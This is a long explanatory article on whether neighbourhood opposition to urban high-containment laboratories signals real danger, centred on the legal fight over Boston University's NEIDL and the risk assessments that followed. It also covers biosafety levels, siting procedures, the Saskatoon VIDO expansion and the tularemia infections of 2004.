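# Neighbourhood opposition to high-containment laboratories in cities, and whether it is a valid sign of danger

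## High-containment laboratories and how sites for them are chosen

Scientists in high-containment laboratories work with pathogens that can cause serious or fatal disease. Governments and universities often put these laboratories in cities, and neighbours often object. The best-documented case is Boston University's National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories (NEIDL). Residents sued to stop it, arguing that its sponsors had not properly studied what an escaped pathogen could do in a crowded neighbourhood. The sponsors held that the danger was very small.

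Whether objections of this kind point to real danger depends partly on how the laboratories work and on how sponsors pick the sites.

### The four biosafety levels

By 1979 two US health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had created a scale of four biosafety levels that institutions around the world now use. Resnik (2024) gives examples for each level in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Level 1 covers organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, such as ordinary *E. coli* bacteria. Level 2 covers agents such as influenza and HIV, and its laboratories need hand-washing sinks and a way to decontaminate waste. Biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) covers agents that travel through the air and can kill people who inhale them, such as tuberculosis bacteria. Biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) covers life-threatening agents that usually have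 no vaccine or treatment, such as the Ebola virus.

Florida State University's *BSL-4* page defines level 4 by a combination of high individual risk of life-threatening disease, possible infection through the air and the lack of any vaccine or therapy. Level 4 does not mean "most contagious", although people often take it that way. The definition mentions air mainly because a worker could breathe the agent in at the bench. How far a disease spreads among the public depends on its basic reproduction number (R0), the average number of people one case infects in a population with no immunity, and an outbreak can grow only if that number exceeds one. Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, but laboratories handle it at level 2 because a good vaccine exists. Ebola has caused large epidemics, but it spreads mainly through contact with the body fluids of people who are already sick.

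Contagiousness does enter the system through risk groups. The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts pathogens into four of these groups, and its description of the highest includes ready transmission from one individual to another. But Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* that a pathogen's risk group does not automatically determine the biosafety level at which a laboratory must handle it; that level depends on an assessment of the particular procedure.

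Level-4 rooms may not be the only ones that matter to a neighbourhood. Some of the agents most able to start a pandemic are handled at level 3, often in laboratories that call themselves "BSL-3+" because they have added extra precautions. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) lists 57 of these laboratories. They study highly pathogenic avian influenza more often than any other agent, and some have worked with the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. There is no international guidance on what the plus sign should mean, and little or no research on whether the extra precautions are enough.

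### Barriers, and the ways past them

A level-3 laboratory is separated from other work areas by two sets of doors with an airlock between them. Fans keep the air pressure inside lower than outside, so air flows in through any small leak in a door seal or wall. The exhaust can pass through HEPA filters as it leaves the building. These dense fibre filters trap particles as small as bacteria and viruses.

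Level 4 laboratories have many additional safeguards. The working area is sealed and is either in a separate building or in an isolated zone of a larger one. It has dedicated air-handling equipment, usually with a backup, and emergency power. Staff treat waste water with heat or chemicals before it goes to the sewer. Engineers also test how the ventilation behaves when part of it fails, since a fan failure could reverse the airflow.

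Most people who work at level 4 wear a full-body suit with its own air supply. The pressure inside the suit is higher than in the room, so air blows outward if the suit tears, and the wearer goes through a decontamination procedure before leaving. Others work at a line of sealed cabinets, reaching in through built-in gloves. Among the 49 level-4 laboratories for which King's College London had this information, 41 used suits, seven used cabinets and one used both. About half of the laboratories whose size is known have less than 200 square metres of floor, roughly the area of a singles tennis court.

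An agent can still get out, most directly when a worker becomes infected without noticing and goes home. Air filters don't prevent this, so laboratories rely on training, prompt reporting of accidents and medical follow-up. An agent can also escape in waste. In 2007 a damaged waste-water pipe at a British high-containment site led to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock. A fire, flood, earthquake or tornado could also break the sealed structure or cut its power for longer than the backup lasts.

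Location affects these routes differently. An infected worker could expose family and fellow commuters wherever the laboratory is, although in a city the first contacts may be far more numerous and an airport may be close. The risk of tornadoes and earthquakes depends on the region, and a livestock disease is most dangerous near farms. A remote site therefore reduces the risk from some accidents but leaves the risk from others unchanged or makes it worse.

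### How many there are, and where they stand

No international registry of these laboratories exists. King's College London counted 69 level-4 laboratories in 27 countries at the beginning of 2023, of which 51 were in operation, three were under construction and 15 were planned. The total was 59 in 2021. Since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, nine countries had announced plans for 12 new ones, most of them in Asia.

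Other totals differ widely, partly because countries define maximum containment differently. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study by Muluneh that found 110 level-4 facilities in 34 countries, and a WHO figure of 43. They also describe all 69 laboratories in the King's College London count as operating or under construction, though some were only planned. Counts differ even within one country. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office counted five American level-4 laboratories, while the Federation of American Scientists listed 12, some of them unfinished or unconfirmed. The figure of 51 operating laboratories is old, but its compilers separated working laboratories from announced ones and checked the count with the laboratories where they could. Level-3 laboratories are far more numerous. Muluneh found 3,515 in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States.

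Most level-4 laboratories are urban. King's College London identified the locations of 62, and 46 of these, about three quarters, had or would have more than 50,000 people living within 2.5 miles. Its report's summary applies that share to operating laboratories alone, but only 51 were in operation, so the 62 must include planned ones. The threshold is fairly low, since 50,000 people spread evenly over a circle of that radius make about 1,000 per square kilometre, the density of many suburbs. "Urban" here therefore includes medium-sized towns as well as places like central Boston. The BSL-3+ laboratories are slightly more urban, at 46 out of 57.

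Sponsors have practical reasons to build these laboratories in cities. A laboratory needs virologists, veterinarians, engineers and safety officers, who are easier to hire where a university already employs them. Hospitals supply patient samples during an outbreak and can treat a worker after an accident. Using existing buildings and animal facilities saves money. Many level-4 laboratories also belong to public health institutes, which do diagnostic work for a whole country and need quick transport. But nearby residents would bear the first effects of an escape, while everyone benefits from a new vaccine. King's College London gives residents some support by warning that dense surroundings could make an accidental release worse. The warning does not cover how likely a release is.

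### From award to opening

In the United States, a high-containment laboratory project usually passes through five steps. The environmental impact report, a study of the project's likely harms and of alternatives to it, is central to them. Federal law requires this study before a large project can go ahead, and some states, such as Massachusetts, require one too.

| Step | Who decides | What residents can do |
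|---|---|---|
| Funder's award | A government agency or foundation, choosing among applicants | Very little, beyond lobbying officials |
| Environmental impact report | The funding agency or the sponsor, depending on the law | Ask early on for particular hazards and other sites to be included |
| Public comment | The same body, which must respond to serious criticisms | Write in, or speak at a hearing |
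| Permits | City planners, building and health officials, and federal regulators of dangerous pathogens | Speak at zoning hearings and press elected officials |
| Court review | A judge | Sue, usually over gaps in the report |

The order of the steps causes much of the friction. An institution may already have won the money for a building on its own land by the time the impact report compares alternative sites. Residents then suspect that the comparison is a formality, and the sponsor has strong reasons to want it to favour the original site.

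Court review is also narrow, because the federal law behind impact reports, the National Environmental Policy Act, governs procedure. It requires an agency to examine the harms and the alternatives, but the agency may still choose a site that is not the safest. A judge who finds the report inadequate can send it back, which may delay the project by years, but this is not a ruling that the laboratory is dangerous. Courts may also refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period, so a neighbourhood that learns of the project late can lose its best argument.

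The public keeps a limited role after a laboratory opens. According to Resnik, NIH requires institutions that receive its money for genetic engineering research to have a biosafety committee of at least five people, including two from outside the institution who represent the local community. Most of these committees also review work with deadly pathogens. They review experiments, though, after the site has been chosen. The main US safety manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, gives residents little to enforce because it is advisory.

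### Saskatoon

The Vaccine and Infectious Disease Organization (VIDO), a research institute of the University of Saskatchewan in Canada, is close to completing new level-4 space in the city of Saskatoon. Global News' *VIDO-InterVac looking to expand to level 4 containment lab* (2022) reports that VIDO was preparing to talk to the city about the plan in January 2022. The Canada Foundation for Innovation, which funds research equipment and buildings, later contributed money to the project, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *New $8.1 million funding for VIDO will protect Canadians and our animals*. In June 2026, VIDO expected certification in 2027, according to Global News' *Saskatoon's VIDO expecting high containment lab certification next year* (2026). It would be the first level-4 laboratory at a Canadian educational institution. Canada's existing level-4 laboratory, in Winnipeg,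 belongs to the federal government.

In *Containment Level 4 in Saskatoon* (2026), the sponsor, VIDO, gives familiar reasons for the site: more than 50 years of infectious disease research there, existing animal and vaccine manufacturing facilities, and skilled jobs. (Canadian documents use "containment level" for what others call "biosafety level".) Level 4 work cannot begin until the laboratory meets federal requirements. The Public Health Agency of Canada oversees it, together with the Canadian Food Inspection Agency where animal pathogens are involved. Canadian law also sets reporting duties for licence holders.

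Saskatoon's residents can raise questions with a Community Liaison Committee, which the university created in 2007 to keep communication open about the safety of the International Vaccine Centre (InterVac), VIDO's level-3 facility. According to the VIDO-Intervac Community Liaison Committee, its members include specialists in emergency measures, veterinary medicine and public health, as well as ordinary citizens, and they monitor safety issues and incidents of public interest. In June 2022 the committee invited the public to an evening meeting at a local museum, where VIDO's director was to explain the upgrade and take questions (University of Saskatchewan, *VIDO Community Liaison Committee Public Meeting*, 2022). Winnipeg's laboratory has a similar committee.

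This is more regular contact than an American comment period offers, and it starts well before a crisis, but it carries less formal power. The committee's stated work is communication and monitoring, and federal agencies decide whether the laboratory may operate. Residents can ask about a hazard through the committee, but they cannot use it to send back a faulty risk assessment.

### Return periods

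Risk assessments often state the frequency of an accident as a return period, the average time between events of one kind. "Once in 500 years" sounds as if nobody alive need worry, and a short formula corrects the impression. Suppose that accidents happen independently of each other and at a constant average rate of one every T years. The chance of having none in t years is then exp(−t/T), so the chance of at least one is

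P = 1 − exp(−t/T).

For a laboratory that operates for 50 years with a return period of 500 years, t/T is 0.1 and P is about 0.095, or 9.5 percent. The same calculation works across laboratories, so if 50 of them each had that return period, the chance of at least one accident among them in a single year would also be about 9.5 percent. If the return period equals the laboratory's lifetime, P is about 63 percent, not 100, because some lifetimes pass without an accident and others include more than one.

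The formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of T, the return period. If analysts put T at 500 years and the true value is 50, they will report a lifetime chance of 9.5 percent when it is actually 63 percent. Analysts also have to specify the event, since a worker's needle-stick, an infection and an outbreak in the city have very different return periods. Many disputes over laboratories are about which event to consider and what value of T to use.

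### What opposition could tell us

Developers and officials often dismiss protest as NIMBY ("not in my back yard"), claiming that residents oppose a facility only because it would be near them. Others treat protest as a safety signal, meaning evidence that should change how dangerous we think a laboratory is. Both views conflate three questions that are better considered separately.

The existence of opposition is evidence of danger only if dangerous proposals attract protest more often than safe ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90 percent of dangerous proposals and 80 percent of safe ones meet opposition. Opposition would then raise the odds that a proposal is dangerous by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, while a lack of opposition would halve them. The real percentages are unknown, and towns that welcomed a laboratory are as important for estimating them as towns that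 fought one.

A large, long campaign against a laboratory may reflect a large hazard, but it may equally reflect money, good lawyers, old grievances against a university, or a sponsor who kept the plan quiet for too long. To learn whether stronger opposition indicates greater danger, one would have to compare the fiercest disputes with the mildest and see where containment later failed.

If residents say that a risk assessment left out the possibility of an infected worker taking the subway home, anyone can check the assessment, whatever the residents' motives. Even if they are right about the omission, the laboratory may still be safe, because a poor assessment does not show that the risk is high.

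## Boston, 2002 to 2007: the proposal, the objections and the court rulings

Klare Allen, a community organiser in the Boston neighbourhood of Roxbury, learned of the plan for the laboratory through an anonymous telephone call. In 2000 she had founded Safety Net, a group that fought unwanted housing developments. *'We Ain't Swinging Yet'* (Katz, 2011) tells the story as Allen remembers it. The caller urged her to go to a meeting that had already begun, where she found Boston University administrators and city staff discussing a laboratory for the Roxbury and South End area. Mark Klempner, the university official who would direct it, told her group not to worry, since Boston already had 4,000 laboratories. A month later another caller sent her to a second meeting, in a university lecture hall, where the speakers talked about anthrax, Ebola and bubonic plague and kept mentioning Roxbury and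 the South End. One of Allen's group asked Klempner whether he ought to tell the community. According to Allen, he said he was open to that if they could get some "competent residents" to meet him. In *Fear in the Air*, a 2004 feature in Boston magazine, Klempner says he does not remember the exchange.

The dates of these meetings are uncertain. Katz puts the first in March 2002, and Allen learned of the plan that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biodefense labs make bad neighbors, residents say*. But in *Allen et al v. National Institutes of Health et al* (2013), Patti Saris, the federal judge who decided the residents' lawsuit, dates the government's call for proposals to October 2002. Boston magazine, writing closer to the events, places the lecture-hall meeting in 2003. A university can discuss a bid before a funder invites one, so March 2002 is possible, though early.

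Brickley writes in *Bioagents in the backyard* that Boston University ran a public relations campaign before it filed its bid. But the campaign seems to have missed the people who lived closest. Katz writes that Allen's group were the only people at the first meeting from the housing that bordered the site.

### The award, the site and the two camps

On 30 September 2003 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, awarded Boston University Medical Center $128 million towards a $178 million building. Seven institutions had applied, and the University of Texas at Galveston was the only other winner. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress had greatly increased spending on defence against biological weapons, and NIAID had concluded that the country had too few high-containment laboratories.

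The site was a parking lot on Albany Street in the South End, close to Roxbury. It was in BioSquare, a research park between the medical centre and an expressway. The building would have 194,000 square feet of floor space, and level-4 space would take up about 16 percent of the usable area. *Boston debates dangers of scientific research in era of WMD*, a May 2004 article in the Christian Science Monitor, mentions a school, an after-school programme and a women's shelter nearby.

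The project had powerful backers. Boston University's *National Biocontainment Laboratory to be built at BMC* (2003) describes the City Hall press conference where Mayor Thomas Menino promised more than 1,300 construction jobs and over 600 permanent ones. Governor Mitt Romney said a briefing had settled his worries about safety. Senator Edward Kennedy, by telephone, called the award important for the country and the economy. Building unions wanted the work, and some neighbours were content. A member of one South End residents' association told a public forum that the university had been good to them. Glen Berkowitz, who lived 1,400 feet from the site, said he did not oppose the plan, according to a local news report that Boston University reposted.

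Opposition spread well beyond the neighbours. Safety Net's main ally was Alternatives for Community and Environment (ACE), a Roxbury organisation that campaigned against environmental burdens on poor areas, such as waste-transfer stations and bus exhaust. Peace groups formed over the Iraq war also joined, as did the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental law group. Chuck Turner, Roxbury's city councillor, proposed an ordinance to ban level-4 laboratories from Boston, though in 2004 he seemed unlikely to get the seven votes it needed. In April 2004, 146 professors at Massachusetts universities wrote to the mayor and the university's trustees that the risk of human error or terrorism was too great, according to The Scientist's *NIH OKs embattled Boston biolab*. Most of the professors had no home near Albany Street to protect, so NIMBYism does not explain their letter, though some had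 other motives, such as distrust of biodefence research.

### What the objectors said

Opponents talked most about the number of people nearby. By ACE's count, the neighbourhood had more than 16,700 residents per square mile, against about 3,400 in Atlanta and 2,600 in San Antonio, where level-4 laboratories already operated. That is roughly 6,400 per square kilometre, more than six times the density implied by King's College London's "urban" threshold. Campaigners went too far when they said that no American level-4 laboratory was in the centre of a city, because Georgia State University, whose campus is in downtown Atlanta, had a small one. They also had a memo from NIAID itself about a proposed level-4 laboratory in Montana. Its writer argued that distance from large populations made an accidental release less likely to become a major public health disaster. NIAID officials replied that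 the memo was unofficial and did not represent the agency's views.

Scientists on the residents' side worried more about staff than about the building. Jonathan King, a microbiologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that workers would make mistakes and that an infected worker could pass a disease on, as had happened after laboratory infections with the SARS virus in Asia. Richard Towle, a vice president of Boston University, answered that the other American laboratories had operated for a combined 73 years without a release "due to a failure" of the building. Even if that is right, it does not address King's point about infected staff.

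At a December 2003 meeting with the Boston Redevelopment Authority, the city's planning agency, residents also asked how pathogens would reach the laboratory and what would happen after an accident on the way. They said the panel could not answer. An agency spokeswoman said a few people had not come to listen.

Others feared an attack. One speaker at a public forum asked what would happen if someone fired a rocket from the highway or flew a plane into the building. The sponsors commissioned a study of such threats but kept it confidential for security reasons, so residents could not check its conclusions.

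Two further objections were about the purpose of the work. Peace activists suspected that a biodefence laboratory would help to make weapons, and they noticed that the government's call for applications required the owner to give preference to NIAID's biodefence research and to give other federal agencies access. NIAID then said that the university would decide what research to do. Klempner said that the university did not intend to do secret work, but NIH reserved the right to do it in a national emergency. David Ozonoff, of Boston University's own School of Public Health, objected that the money would go to rare and exotic agents while more pressing diseases were underfunded. Neither objection is evidence about the chance of an escape, though secrecy would make safety harder for outsiders to check.

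Residents also called the choice of neighbourhood unfair. Pat Hynes, a professor of environmental health at the university, said that its planners had ignored the area's historical burden, and a regular visitor to the women's shelter pointed out that people there already breathed fumes from the interstate. The National Institutes of Health conceded that this was an environmental justice community, since at least a quarter of its residents belonged to minorities. The agency's *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories Final Environmental Impact Statement*, issued in December 2005, nevertheless found no disproportionate effect, because the building would be similar to other research buildings in the area. That reasoning assumed the point in dispute, which was whether a level-4 laboratory is like other research buildings.

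Finally, opponents wanted the sponsors to look at other sites. King suggested Fort Devens, 35 miles from the city, and accused the university of wanting the laboratory downtown for its prestige. The university gave the usual reasons for a city site, such as nearby hospitals and shared equipment. State law required some comparison of alternatives, so this complaint and the one about contagion had the most legal force.

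### The first impact report

The state's review began before anyone proposed the laboratory. In August 1999 University Associates, a partnership that included Boston University, told Massachusetts that it wanted to build a second phase of BioSquare with two research buildings, a garage and a helipad. The Secretary of Environmental Affairs, who was in charge of the review, listed the topics to study, such as traffic, parking, air quality and sewers. According to Justice Francis Spina's 2007 opinion for the state's highest court in *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority*, the sponsors told the Secretary's office in 2003 that they had added a laboratory to the plan, and an assistant secretary replied that the original list was still sufficient, provided that they fully described the change.

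University Associates filed its draft environmental impact report on 30 September 2003, the day of the federal award. The draft dealt with wind, shadows, storm drains and glare from windows. It contained little about the laboratory beyond a note that a plot once meant for a hotel would now have other uses, to meet the laboratory's safety and security needs.

ACE's staff wrote in a long comment letter that the draft was fatally deficient because it never explained that the sponsors planned a level-4 laboratory for experiments on the most dangerous live viruses known. Without that fact, they argued, readers could not judge the harm to the neighbourhood or compare the design and site with alternatives. ACE asked the Secretary to demand a new draft and repeatedly pressed for a study of less crowded locations.

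The Secretary accepted the draft as adequate on 1 December 2003, but required the final version to include much of what ACE wanted. The sponsors had to describe the work and its hazards, cover the transport of pathogens and analyse a worst-case scenario in which containment failed. They also had to answer the public comments, ACE's letter in particular.

University Associates filed the final report on 30 July 2004. A consulting firm, RWDI, had worked out the worst case. In this scenario, someone dropped a container of dried anthrax, releasing ten billion spores, and every containment system failed at once, so the exhaust system blew spores out of the building for half an hour. RWDI assumed that only 400,000 spores would be airborne and small enough to inhale, because most would settle. It calculated that a person who stood in the worst spot for the whole half hour would inhale 0.0024 spores.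 RWDI concluded that the risk to the public was practically zero, because nobody can inhale part of a spore.

The last step is arithmetically wrong. The figure of 0.0024 is an average, so about one person in 400 standing in that spot would inhale a spore. One spore would very rarely make anyone ill, so the danger from this accident is still tiny, but a careful reviewer should have caught the error.

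The choice of agent mattered much more. RWDI picked anthrax because its spores survive sunlight and dry air and spread easily on the wind, which makes it a demanding test of a leak. But anthrax does not pass from person to person, so only people who breathe in spores from the building can become victims. A contagious agent could infect one technician or commuter and then spread through the city without any leak in the ventilation. By testing only anthrax, the sponsors left out the case in which the density of the South End matters most. They discussed staff infections, escaped animals, transport accidents, theft and terrorism briefly and concluded that each risk was insignificant or negligible.

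They also left out alternative sites. They wrote to ACE only that the nation needed such laboratories and that Boston was a centre of biomedical research. They added, in a reply to another residents' association, that a rural site would lose the benefit of shared people and equipment.

The Secretary certified the final report on 15 November 2004. Some accounts give August 2004, which is almost certainly wrong. Spina gives the November date several times, as does Manzo (2007) in *SJC sides with opponents of BU BioLab*, and state rules required at least 30 days of public comment after the filing on 30 July. Writers who give August may have confused the certificate with the filing.

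In its own impact report of December 2005, NIH again used anthrax for the quantitative worst case and again called the risk to the public negligible. The only alternative it studied in detail was not to build. It dismissed sites outside Boston because they were unfeasible, had no environmental advantage or did not serve the project's purpose. By then opponents had been asking about contagion and location for two years.

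### Three infections in another laboratory

When the state was weighing the final report, three Boston University researchers had already caught tularemia at work while developing a vaccine against it. Tularemia, also known as rabbit fever, is a bacterial disease that does not spread between people. When people inhale the bacteria, it can kill 30 to 60 percent of those who go untreated. The researchers believed they had a weakened strain that had never made anyone ill, and they worked with it in a level-2 laboratory. *Report of Pneumonic Tularemia in Three Boston University Researchers* (M. Anita Barry, 2005) gives the results of the city health department's investigation.

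| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2004 | The university receives a vial from the University of Nebraska, labelled as the weakened strain but contaminated with a virulent one |
| Late May | Two researchers fall ill |
| 30 July | University Associates files the final impact report |
| Late September | A third researcher falls ill |
| October | DNA tests show differences between stocks that should have been identical |
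| 10 November | The city health department learns of the three illnesses |
| 12 November | The university, the city, the state, CDC and the FBI hold a call and agree to stop all tularemia work at once |
| 15 November | The Secretary of Environmental Affairs certifies the impact report |
| 12 January 2005 | The Boston Zoning Commission gives the project its last city approval |
| 18 January | The university and health officials make the infections public |

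All three recovered, one after a week in hospital. They had gone to three different places for treatment, and no doctor recognised tularemia.

Barry's team interviewed 62 of the 77 people who worked on the floor and tested blood from 57. They found no other infections and concluded that the public had never been in danger. But researchers described routine failures to follow safety rules. Of 25 who counted bacterial colonies, only eight said they always did so inside a protective cabinet. The university had no system for checking that the organisms it received were the ones it had ordered, and its biosafety committee could not make laboratories comply. Barry wrote that with proper monitoring of staff health, the university would probably have noticed the cluster earlier and might have prevented the third case. The investigators never found out how the virulent strain got into the vial.

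When the sponsors told the state in the impact report that the risk of staff infections was insignificant, two people at the university's medical campus were ill, or had just been, with an infection from the laboratory. The Conservation Law Foundation soon went back to the filings of summer 2004, and in *Three researchers exposed at BU Lab* it renewed its demand for a study of other sites. University Associates informed the Secretary of the infections on 11 February 2005, three months after the city had heard. It said that it had not known of them when it filed, because the state laboratory confirmed them only on 12 November. The Secretary found no evidence of knowing or inadvertent concealment and declined to reopen the review.

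Based on the public evidence, the university's explanation is believable for July. It does not help the sponsors' case much, because they had been unaware of a safety failure. An institution that cannot tell when its staff are infected at work can have a good safety record even if it is unsafe.

The failure to disclose the infections between November and January is harder to excuse. City and state health officials had decided that they did not need to tell the public because it faced no threat. Meanwhile, the Boston Redevelopment Authority approved the project in December, and the Zoning Commission did so on 12 January. Boston University Medical Center's *Zoning Commission Board Approves BioSquare II and Biosafety Lab* (2005) announced the commission's approval that day. Kittredge's *BU BSL-4 lab faces more scrutiny* dates the public disclosure to 18 January, six days later. Residents who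 came to speak against the laboratory certainly did not know of the infections, and there is no record of whether any member of the two boards did.

Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, stood by the university. In the Boston Globe's *Key US figure boosts BU biolab plan*, from February 2005, he said that the infections did not shake his confidence and blamed one investigator who had not followed protocol. He called such an event in the level-4 laboratory "almost inconceivable". He had a point, because everyone at level 4 wears an air-supplied suit and assumes that the material can kill, so a mislabelled vial would matter far less. But blaming one investigator is hard to reconcile with the findings Barry published a month later. She found poor health monitoring, late reporting and a weak biosafety committee, which are faults of the whole institution that was going to run the new building.

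So the infections justified doubts about the university's management, but they gave little evidence of how a level-4 suite would perform or how a contagious disease would affect the South End.

### The rulings of 2006

Allen and other residents had sued the sponsors in state court over the impact report. On 2 August 2006 Judge Ralph Gants of the Superior Court ruled for them. He found the Secretary's approval of the report "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that it had no rational basis, because the sponsors had not considered a worst-case scenario with a contagious pathogen or asked whether a release would do materially less harm at a feasible site with fewer people around it. Gants cancelled the certificate and sent the matter back to the Secretary, who in September ordered a supplementary report on both points.

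The ruling did not stop construction, which had begun in March. A spokeswoman quoted in GlobeSt's *Court Orders Review for BU's Bio Lab* (2006) said the work would continue.

Residents and the Conservation Law Foundation had also sued NIH in federal court in May 2006, under the National Environmental Policy Act. In June they asked Judge Saris for a preliminary injunction, which would freeze federal money until the case ended. On 13 September, six weeks after Gants's ruling, NIH told her that it would carry out further studies of contagious agents and of less populated sites. Boston University called its part in this voluntary. A lawyer for the residents suspected that the university wanted to repair the impression it had left in state court and avoid an injunction.

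Saris let the building go ahead on 20 October 2006. Some accounts say she refused the injunction, which describes the effect but is legally imprecise. In her own later chronology, she writes that she deferred the decision until NIH had finished its new study. Jahnke (2006), in *Court ruling says Biosafety lab construction may continue*, written for the university's news service, reports that Saris found a halt would not be in the public interest at that time. Miller, in *Boston biolab plan will be reassessed*, reports her reasoning that construction could safely continue because the building would still be useful for lower-level research if level 4 proved unsuitable there.

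Legally that is sensible, since an unfinished building harms nobody. But it put the residents at a disadvantage, because every month of construction made other sites relatively more expensive, and the comparison between sites was supposed to inform the choice of location. Three days after the order, 50 to 60 residents met NIH officials and complained of short notice and too few answers. The following June the university's liaison committee held its first public forum on the laboratory. In Boston University's *Why Here, Why Now*, Berkowitz, who chaired the committee, called the forums in some respects the first real two-way conversation between the public and the people who would run the building.

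### The high court's reasoning

The sponsors appealed against Gants's order, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided the case, Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority, on 13 December 2007. It upheld Gants on both points.

The main dispute was over the word "likely." The state's environmental policy act directs the Secretary to limit an impact report to issues that are "likely" to cause damage to the environment. The sponsors argued that a release from a laboratory with so many safeguards was very unlikely, so the law did not require anyone to study it. Spina, writing for the court, disagreed and said the Secretary must ask whether a release would be likely to cause damage if it happened, even if the chance of a release is remote.

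The sponsors' argument was about the chance of a release in a given year, but the court held that the duty to study depends on the chance that a release would do serious harm. If a release happened once every 500 years on average, and one release in ten did serious harm, serious harm would occur once every 5,000 years on average. Under the court's reading, the sponsors would still have to study that harm if a release was likely enough to cause it, however small the yearly chance of the harm.

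Spina considered q "extraordinarily high", since level-4 researchers handle virulent, infectious agents and this laboratory would stand in a crowded district. He had no estimate to rely on, which was the residents' complaint. His inference is weaker than it looks, because level 4 does not mean "most contagious". A release of Ebola, the agent that residents mentioned most, could easily infect only one person. The SARS virus, which the university also planned to study, is a level-3 agent that can spread through the air. A good worst-case study would need to cover agents from both levels.

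The court's reasoning is stronger on the report's omission of a contagious agent, because it rests on the report's purpose. State agencies use an impact report to decide what permits to give and what precautions to require. An outbreak that spreads from person to person would present them with problems that a cloud of anthrax would not, and the sponsors had given them no information about one. Spina called this a "substantial oversight". He listed ways a contagious agent might get out, including laboratory accidents, escaped animals, theft and transport. He noted that state rules barred vehicles carrying infectious material from the city's highway tunnels, so deliveries would probably use local streets. Residents had asked about those deliveries in 2003.

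The court was more cautious about alternative sites. Spina accepted that the law did not clearly entitle residents to a comparison with other places, as opposed to other designs on the same plot. The sponsors lost on this point because the Secretary had told them to answer ACE's letter, which repeatedly asked for such a comparison, and they had not even explained why other places would not work. If the letter had not raised the subject, they might well have won.

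Justice Robert Cordy agreed with the result but wanted a narrower ruling. He would have dismissed the appeal, since the Secretary had already ordered the new study. He thought the law did not require the Secretary to demand worst-case scenarios for remote events. He pointed out that hospitals, prisons and food plants might also release contagious germs, and said the ruling should not oblige all of them to write such studies. He thought the Secretary's mistake was to order two analyses and then approve a report that contained neither.

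Even on that reading, the residents had won a ruling that *Supreme Judicial Court Finds MEPA Certification Arbitrary* (2008), a note by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, calls unusual because courts normally leave the Secretary wide discretion. The judges agreed with ACE's 2003 letter about what was missing, but did not rule on whether the laboratory was dangerous.

The university said it was confident that a further study would satisfy the court. NIH had already drafted its new federal study, but the National Research Council (NRC), an expert body that reviews science for the government, had rejected the draft as unsound a few weeks before the ruling. The building on Albany Street was more than 70 percent complete. The university's spokeswoman declined to speculate about what would happen to it if the state refused to allow level-4 research.

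## Boston: the risk assessments of 2007 and 2012

NIH completed a draft of its new study in July 2007. Earlier reports on the laboratory had not modelled a contagious agent or compared other sites in detail, so the analysts modelled releases of four viruses (Ebola, Sabiá, monkeypox and Rift Valley fever) at Albany Street, a 210-acre property in suburban Tyngsborough, Massachusetts, and a 700-acre property in rural Peterborough, New Hampshire. They found that the city site was no worse than the other two. *NIH Study Supports South End Location for Biosafety Lab* (Jahnke, 2007), an article from the university's news service, described Albany Street as "as safe as, or safer than" the alternatives.

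Massachusetts asked the NRC for a second opinion, and the NRC appointed 11 specialists in fields such as epidemiology, microbiology, biosafety and risk analysis. In a letter of November 2007, which the National Academies published, they called the draft "not sound and credible". They wrote that NIH had not developed proper worst-case scenarios or supplied enough information to compare the sites.

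### Why the three sites looked alike

The committee objected above all to the choice of agents. The four viruses had basic reproduction numbers near or below one, and this largely settled the comparison in advance. If each case infects R0 others on average and R0 is below one, a single infected person leads to an expected total, counting that person, of

1 + R0 + R0² + … = 1/(1 − R0).

With R0 at 0.5 the total is two cases, and with R0 at 0.8 it is five. Such a short chain usually ends within a household or a hospital ward, wherever the laboratory is. Population density could therefore hardly have affected the results for these agents, though the committee complained that it had no effect. Influenza or SARS would have been a proper test of density, because one patient can infect several others and crowding gives the virus more chances to spread.

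The analysts had not examined uncertainty either. They had to guess many of their inputs, and unless readers know how much a wrong guess would change the results, they cannot tell whether a difference between sites is real or comes from the assumptions. The analysts had also assumed that staff at all three sites would drive to work, and that people were unlikely to take a train or bus to the South End. The committee suggested that NIH find out whether airborne diseases spread more easily on crowded trains and buses.

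Residents contributed to the poor choice of agents. NIH had consulted them and, influenced by their answers, leaned towards diseases that people dread but that do not spread easily, especially Ebola. The committee pointed out that some level-3 agents may present more serious risks than level-4 agents. Residents were right that the assessment needed a contagious agent, but the agents they feared most were not contagious enough to be good choices.

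The committee also said that it was not judging the Albany Street site and that the risk might turn out to be low at all three sites. It accepted that the country needed high-containment laboratories, including level-4 ones.

### Four years of revision

In early 2008 NIH appointed a Blue Ribbon Panel of 16 outside experts to guide a new assessment, and it asked the NRC committee to keep reviewing the work. NIH later hired the consulting firm Tetra Tech to carry out the assessment, with modellers from the University of Utah.

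The committee first advised NIH, in National Research Council (2008), to build the assessment around three questions: what could go wrong, how likely it was, and what the consequences would be. It said NIH should begin with plausible accidents, including mistakes by staff, and might then analyse one very unlikely but credible disaster. The agents should differ in how they spread, and the outcomes should range from no further infections to an outbreak that keeps growing. Any mathematical model should include a thorough analysis of its uncertainty.

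In April 2010 the committee approved of the plans made by NIH's contractors, but in September, after seeing sample results, it said it could not endorse the analyses as scientifically and technically sound. A year later it received a draft that was 1,700 pages long and about 90 percent complete. In its last letter, the National Research Council's *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health on Preparation of Additional* (2011), the committee called this draft a substantial improvement, "closer to reaching its goal" of being sound, and told NIH that it needed no further advice from the committee. The committee's final verdict therefore applies to an incomplete draft.

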